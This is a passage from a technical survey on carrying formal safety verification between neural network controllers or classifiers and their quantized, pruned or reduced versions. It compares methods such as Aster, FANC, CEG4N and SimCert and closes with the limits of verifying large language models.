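Xiang and Shao report that this took 1.099 seconds, about 11 times faster than the 12.355 seconds it took with the original network. The shorter time excludes calculating the distance, which they treat as a one-off. Their algorithm also doesn't check that the sensor readings stay within the set of inputs for which the distance holds.

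*Accelerating Safety Verification of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Shao, Wang and Xiang, 2023) applied the approach to a network that models a magnetic levitation device rather than controlling it. The error enters the next state directly instead of through a control action, but it can build up in the same way.

### The halved distance

In the third step, Proposition 1 enlarges the set by only half the distance, which is the error described earlier. If the small network always outputs 0 and the original always outputs 1, the enlarged set runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and excludes the original's only output.

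The version published in the proceedings of a December 2022 control conference repeats the error, with the same formula and the same halving in the algorithm. Xiang and Shao's earlier paper on ACAS Xu doesn't have this error. In it, they draw a band around the output of a small network to enclose the output of a large random one, and the band extends by the full distance, 26.1227, on either side. In the later paper, they may have confused the radius of a ball with its diameter.

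The cruise control result probably still holds, because in the published plot the set of distances computed with the small network encloses the set computed with the original. This is reassuring for this one example, but we know it only because Xiang and Shao also analyzed the original network, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

The car's equations give a rough estimate of the error's effect. If the acceleration command is too high by δ for the full 3 seconds, with no friction or correction by the controller, the car ends up 3.25δ further forward and 2.50δ faster. The extra speed raises the required distance by 1.4 × 2.50δ = 3.50δ, so the error reduces the safety margin by 6.75δ in total. That is 6.9 for the full allowance of 1.0234 and 3.5 for half of it. The cars start at least 83 apart and need at most 52.3, which leaves a margin of about 30, and the front car's braking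 uses roughly 6.5 of that. The missing 3.5 is therefore unlikely to change the verdict here, though it could if the cars started closer together.

### Choosing the precision to meet an error bound

One can also start from the error that the control loop tolerates and choose a precision that keeps d below it, rather than quantizing the network first and then measuring d. Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) automated this with a tool called Aster in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*. Here the real-valued network f is verified, and the result carries over to the fixed-point version.

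Aster takes a trained network, a range for each input and a maximum output error ε. It first uses interval arithmetic to find how large each value in the network can get, which determines the number of bits needed before the binary point. An input between −0.6 and 9.55, for instance, needs five bits, including one for the sign. That leaves 27 bits of a 32-bit number for the fraction, so truncation changes the input by at most 2^−27.

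Aster sets the remaining precisions by solving a mixed-integer linear program. The program minimizes the total number of bits while keeping the accumulated error below ε and ensuring that no value overflows, even after rounding. To keep the constraints linear, Aster treats each dot product as a single operation and overestimates some of the errors. Precision can differ between operations because some affect the output more than others.

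One example, a controller for a simple car model, has four inputs, 500 hidden neurons and two outputs. For ε = 0.001, Aster took under 50 seconds to assign each operation between 18 and 34 bits. Daisy, an older general-purpose tool, took more than 2.7 hours. On a programmable chip, Aster's version of the controller ran in 27 clock cycles and Daisy's in 178.

This example assumes an error bound of 0.001. Lohar and colleagues explain that safety proofs for controllers can typically allow for bounded errors, and they leave the user to supply the bound. The quantized car controller is guaranteed to stay within 0.001 of the original, but showing that it is safe requires a separate proof that the control loop tolerates an error of that size.

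Rounding was a concern in control engineering before neural networks. In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues construct controllers for linear systems, accounting for finite-precision arithmetic from the start, so no transfer is needed.

### Deriving the error bound from a safety proof

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) supply the missing proof in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*. They prove that a real-valued controller stays safe for an unlimited time under any disturbance up to a stated size, then generate fixed-point code whose error is no larger than that size. Safety again transfers from f to the quantized version.

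The method starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state, and a proof that following this rule keeps the system safe forever. A network is safe if it always picks an allowed action. To cover errors, the action must still be allowed after any disturbance up to δ.

Some envelopes tolerate no error. For example, a robot that chooses a new speed v once per second is safe if v is at most p, its distance from a wall. If the robot can only move towards the wall, the only safe speed at the wall is exactly 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Greater precision would not fix this unless the arithmetic were exact. Letting the robot reverse would, because it could then back away far enough to absorb the error.

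Teuber and colleagues use a simple formula in place of a network for this robot:

$$v = M - \frac{100}{p + 10}.$$

With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, which is safe in real arithmetic but leaves no margin. With M = 9.5, it backs away at a speed of 0.5. The proof shows that this second version is safe even when the measured distance and the speed are each off by up to 0.25. With both errors at their worst, the robot still backs away from the wall, but at only about 0.006. A uniform 32-bit version had an error of at most 0.00000537 and took 68 clock cycles. Because the proof allows a much larger error, Daisy could generate a version that used at most 17 bits and took 30 cycles.

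An existing envelope for adaptive cruise control had the same problem. It guaranteed safety as long as full braking would avoid a crash, which assumes that the car brakes at exactly full strength. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the envelope before they could prove that the controller tolerates an acceleration error of 1.0. They also verified a cruise controller that chooses among three actions, and two networks that issue vertical advisories to avoid aircraft collisions.

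| Controller | Verification in exact arithmetic | Verification with errors allowed | Bits needed if all values use the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 32 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 42 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 42 |

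Allowing for errors made verification slower but still practical. However, the continuous cruise controller needed 31 or 32 bits per value, even with a tolerance as large as 1.0. The widths are probably this large because the tool overestimates both the range of the values and the errors, so a much smaller width might be safe in practice. But the results don't extend to the 4-bit and 8-bit networks for which quantization matters most. Teuber and colleagues couldn't use Aster instead, partly because its range estimates are too loose for deeper networks.

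When a controller chooses from a list of actions, a tiny error in two nearly equal scores can switch the choice from no acceleration to full braking, so a small d doesn't mean a small disturbance to the car. Both actions need to be safe in the states where the choice can switch. The proof for the three-action controller covers this for score errors of up to 0.01. In the aircraft simulations of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, by contrast, nothing limited where the 8-bit networks could disagree with the original, and the aircraft drifted miles off course.

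### Starting from the quantized controller

The argument also works in the other direction. If the loop under q tolerates disturbances up to δ and d is smaller than δ, the loop under f is safe and tolerates disturbances up to δ − d. For an envelope, the verifier must show that q(x) + e is an allowed action for every state x the proof covers and every error e up to D. Aster could supply the bound on d, since it guarantees that the fixed-point network stays within ε of the original.

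The verification tools are a bigger obstacle. Teuber and colleagues point out that bit-vector verifiers can't handle the polynomial constraints over real numbers that their envelopes require. The integer programs that model rounding exactly accept only linear constraints. They could handle the robot, whose rule is linear, but an envelope with squared speeds, such as one based on stopping distance, would first need a conservative linear approximation.

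Teuber and colleagues also mention two approaches that cover only a finite time. Thevendhriya, Ghosh and Lohar (2024) combined bounds on fixed-point errors with an analysis of the states that a loop can reach. Another recent method bounds how far apart two neural controllers can drive the same system. A transfer from q to f needs this comparison, but the method doesn't include a sound way to quantize the network.

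## When is the transfer worth its cost, and what are the alternatives?

The main objection to transferring a proof from q is that anyone who can bound the output distance d has the weights of f and could verify f directly. Bounding d requires analyzing both f and q over the same input region that direct verification would cover, and computing d exactly is as hard in the worst case as verifying f. An exact program for d encodes both networks in full, so it is larger than the program that verifies f alone. For one property on one region, transferring the proof is hard to justify.

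The transfer can be worthwhile because the distance d doesn't depend on the unsafe set, so one bound works for every property on the region. The bound also doesn't have to be exact. If the margin is 0.5, a bound of 0.4 that takes less than a second to compute is as useful as the true value.

### The break-even point

Let V_f be the time it takes to verify one property of f, V_q the time it takes to verify the same property of q with its margin, and B the time it takes to bound d. Suppose there are k properties on the region and a share p of them transfers. The rest still require direct verification of f, so the total time is

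$$B + kV_q + k(1-p)V_f,$$

compared with kV_f for verifying f directly every time. The transfer saves time if

$$B < k\,(pV_f - V_q).$$

The expression in brackets is the average computation saved per property. If it is negative, no number of properties makes up for the computation spent on the distance bound.

The following numbers are invented. Verifying a property takes 60 minutes for f and 20 for q, and bounding d takes 90.

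| Share that transfers | Proofs about q | Saving per property | Properties needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Still to do | 28 minutes | 4 |
| 50% | Still to do | 10 minutes | 10 |
| 30% | Still to do | −2 minutes | Never |
| 80% | Already available | 48 minutes | 2 |
| 30% | Already available | 18 minutes | 6 |

The last two rows assume that engineers had to verify q anyway, because it runs on the device, and that somebody recorded the margins. If the only record were a "safe" verdict, they would have to run the verification again. If the proofs don't exist yet and q takes as long to verify as f, the transfer saves no time, whatever the value of p. That may be common, because verifiers left more questions unresolved on quantized image classifiers than on the originals.

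The distance bound can take very little time to compute. On ACAS Xu networks, the zonotope and symbolic analyses that Debbas and colleagues compared all averaged less than a second. At such speeds B hardly matters. The tightness of the bound matters more, because it determines how many properties transfer. It makes sense to try the fastest method first and use slower ones only if its bound isn't below the margin. Debbas and colleagues suggest plain zonotopes for such rapid screening.

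A formula can be enough to transfer a proof between networks. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) verifies a pruned network and transfers the result to the original, using a formula that adds up the weight changes layer by layer to get a limit τ on the difference in any score. The original is certainly robust around an image if the pruned network's score gap stays above 2τ throughout the region, and certainly not robust if the gap falls below −2τ anywhere in it. Only the images in between require verifying the original directly.

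A collision-avoidance network may have several properties on one region, but image robustness usually has one property per image, each with its own region. A single bound for all inputs removes the need to compute one for each region, but it is looser. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool takes up to 15 hours for the ten digits, and its result then applies to any number of images. Its bound for MNIST was too loose to be very useful at 8 bits, though it worked well at 12.

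### Check the original network's own bounds first

Differential analysis computes ranges for the neurons of f while bounding the difference, and those ranges may already prove the property. For the two-input network from the QEBVerif paper, the proof of "at most 0.62" needed several allowances to transfer from q to f. But interval analysis of f over the same real inputs gives an upper bound of 0.465 on the output, which proves the property of f without using q.

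The transfer is useful when this quick check fails, exact verification of f takes too long, and q is much easier to verify. Rounding the inputs can make q much easier to verify, as it did for Jia and Rinard's five-input network. But a grid coarse enough to enumerate can also make d large.

### The case against verifying in two steps

In the QVIP paper, Zhang and colleagues consider the opposite direction, verifying f and then using differential verification to reach a verdict on q. They reject this approach partly because the differential methods available at the time were incomplete and could raise false alarms even if f was robust. The other reason is that quantization can make a robust network non-robust or the reverse. They conclude that quantized networks need their own verifiers.

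The second reason shows that we can't assume robustness carries over, but it isn't an objection to a test that compares d with m, because the transfer fails that test whenever f is unsafe.

The first reason became weaker later in 2022, when Zhang and colleagues published QEBVerif, which is complete for error bounds on the input grid.

The combined test is incomplete even with a complete method for d. It can fail when f is safe, as it did for "at most 0.8" in the worked example, and the engineer then has to verify f directly.

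### Four alternatives

Other methods also use the similarity between a network and its compressed version, but they give different guarantees.

| Approach | What has to be proved | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable proof templates | The property for f, then a shorter proof for each compressed version | Each compressed version is safe |
| Sound network reduction | The property for a smaller network that includes the reduction error | The original is safe |
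| Search for an equivalent quantization | Both networks choose the same class throughout a region | Robustness carries over in both directions |
| Probabilistic similarity | The outputs are close on most of a region | A proof about one network covers most of the region for the other |

**Proof templates.** Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, verify f once and reuse part of the work for its quantized and pruned versions. Their tool, FANC, works in four steps:

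1. Run f on the centre of the input region up to some hidden layer, and draw a box around the values there.
2. Enlarge the box for as long as the verifier can prove that the remaining layers turn everything in it into safe outputs. This box is the template.
3. Adjust the template so that the same is true of the remaining layers of the compressed network.
4. Push the input region through the compressed network up to the chosen layer. If the result fits inside the adjusted template, the property holds and the verifier can stop there.

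In an example from the paper, a hidden neuron computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, so its values range from 1.5 to 2.5. If compression changes the first weight to 6, the top of the range rises to 2.6. A template that extends to 3 would still contain the new range, but one that only just enclosed the original values would not. FANC therefore makes the templates as large as it can.

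Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four architectures, both fully connected and convolutional, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than running the verifier DeepZ from scratch on quantized networks (median 1.55) and up to 2.8 times faster on pruned ones (median 1.48), so it typically saved about a third of the time. It proves as many properties as DeepZ does, so it loses no proofs, unlike the comparison of d with m. Templates made from q should in principle also speed up the verification of f, but the experiments didn't test this.

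*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses a different part of the proof. An exact verifier searches through combinations of ReLUs being on or off. When it rules out a combination, it can record a small set of conditions that cannot all hold. If they also cannot all hold in the compressed network, the verifier can skip that part of the search. Many of these sets remained valid after quantization, but searching pruned networks took more work. The paper acknowledges that overall running times may not be satisfactory and attributes this largely to the conventional linear-programming solver it used.

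Ladner and Althoff (2023) present a sound network reduction method in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*. It builds the error into the smaller network, so there is no separate distance to compute. For a given input region, the method removes neurons whose values hardly vary and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer's biases.

Suppose two neurons always output between 0.98 and 1 in the region, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 0.5 and −0.3. Together they contribute between 0.19 and 0.206. The reduced network drops both neurons and adds this interval to the next neuron's bias. It still includes every value the original could compute there, so if the reduced network has no unsafe output, neither does the original.

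As in a transfer from q to f, the proof is carried over from the simpler network, here the reduced one, to the original. The method works for any activation function applied to each neuron separately. Ladner and Althoff illustrate it with an MNIST network of six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, many of which output almost exactly 0 or 1 for a given image. They report that the method can reduce a network to a fraction of its neurons with little loss of precision, and that verification time falls to a similar degree. Each reduced network is valid only for the input region it was built for, so a new region usually requires a new reduction.

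One could treat quantization the same way by replacing each rounded weight with an interval that contains the original weight. A proof about the resulting interval network would cover f directly. But the fast integer methods for q wouldn't apply, because the interval network would no longer be an integer network.

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) searches for a quantized network q that provably chooses the same class as f, instead of accepting a given q. A genetic algorithm proposes a number of bits for each layer, trying to keep the total low. A model checker, a program that searches for inputs on which software breaks a rule, then compares the two networks over small regions around sample inputs. If it finds an input on which they disagree, the genetic algorithm's next proposal must make them agree on that input.

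The search succeeded within minutes for five ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, assigning 5 to 14 bits to each layer. The two MNIST networks were smaller, with at most 35 ReLU neurons. The method succeeded on both when at most 10 of the 784 pixels could vary, but timed out when all 784 could. Every successful run accepted the first proposal, so the experiments hardly tested the feedback from counterexamples.

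Equivalence holds only in the regions the model checker covered. On a small flower-classification dataset, the quantized network passed every equivalence check, yet its accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33%. These networks also keep hidden values in double precision, so the result doesn't cover integer-only hardware.

Whether robustness can be transferred from q to f also depends on what the model checker proved. The paper's formal description assumes that f always gives the correct class in the region and checks only that q does too. But a transfer to f is supposed to establish that assumption. The paper's sample code instead compares the outputs of f and q, which would support a transfer in either direction.

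**Probabilistic similarity.** *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proves that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the region's volume, rather than everywhere in it. If q is safe on the whole region with a margin above ε, then f is safe on at least that fraction.

SimCert uses differential analysis to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs from below and above by linear functions of the input. It then treats the input as random and applies Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of a quantity to limit how often it strays far from its average. In the paper's one-input example, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Bernstein's inequality guarantees that the difference is at most 0.5 in size with probability at least 0.236, while Hoeffding's inequality, which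 ignores the variance, guarantees only 0.139. Both figures are well below the 0.778 that the two linear functions guarantee when the probability is computed exactly, since the upper function never reaches 0.5 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x exceeds −0.556. With many inputs, the exact probability is harder to compute.

The largest test compared pruned versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier to the original, which had five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each. The test let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. After 1% pruning, the older tool NeuroDiff proved that the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.015 for every input up to a radius of 0.460. SimCert guaranteed the same for 99.99% of inputs up to a radius of 0.500. With more pruning and larger permitted differences, SimCert's probabilistic radius was 17% to 20% larger than NeuroDiff's worst-case radius.

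That is a small gain for giving up certainty. The remaining 0.01% of the region may contain an unsafe input, which an attacker would look for. Li and colleagues argue that rejecting an efficient network over a negligible probability of failure wastes an opportunity. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary random inputs whose distribution resembles the one in the calculation, but a negligible probability of failure doesn't prove a property that has to hold for every input.

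### How large can the networks be?

These are among the largest networks for which sound distance bounds have been published:

| Comparison | Method | Hidden neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f and q, ACAS Xu | Zonotopes (2026) | 300 | Narrow bounds on small regions only |
| f and q, MNIST | QEBVerif, exact search | Up to 1,024 | Most questions settled within an hour each |
| f and q, MNIST | QEBVerif, symbolic analysis | 4,096 | 27 of 150 bounds proved |
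| Original and pruned network, CIFAR-10 | NeuroDiff | 10,240 | Bounds from 0.015 to 0.12, with 30 pixels varying |

The last network has about 23 million weights, but NeuroDiff can't handle rounded hidden values. The largest fully quantized network in the table has about 4 million weights, and most of its bounds remained unproved.

A transfer from q to f also needs the margin of q, so it scales only as far as the more limited of the two analyses. Published neuron counts can overstate how large a quantized network exact verifiers can handle. The QVIP networks have 858 to 894 neurons, but only 64 to 100 of these are hidden, and the rest are 784 input pixels and 10 outputs.

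Newer work improves the bounds but has not reached much larger networks. According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 method by Huang and others divides the comparison of a network with its quantized version into parts and runs them in parallel on a computing cluster. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends differential analysis to networks whose activation functions have been replaced by polynomials. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. When the bounds are too loose, the method picks a neuron and handles the cases where its value rises and falls between the two inputs separately. The paper tests this on 817 problems from ACAS Xu and small image datasets. The same kind of split should also tighten bounds on the difference between f and q, since differential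 analysis already tracks that difference at every neuron.

None of these methods comes close to handling current large language models. Even a small one, with 7 billion weights, has about 300 times as many as the pruned CIFAR-10 network. Language models are also transformers, which combine words using operations that the feed-forward methods above don't cover. Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) write in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that verification of language models still relies mainly on empirical probing and testing. They propose translating transformers into weighted automata, a simpler class of mathematical models with established verification tools.

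*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier for language models that computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has a given property. The verifier explores the possible responses and adds up their probabilities. Because each result covers only one model and one prompt, it doesn't bound the distance between a model and its quantized version over a set of inputs. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published bound of that kind for a large language model.
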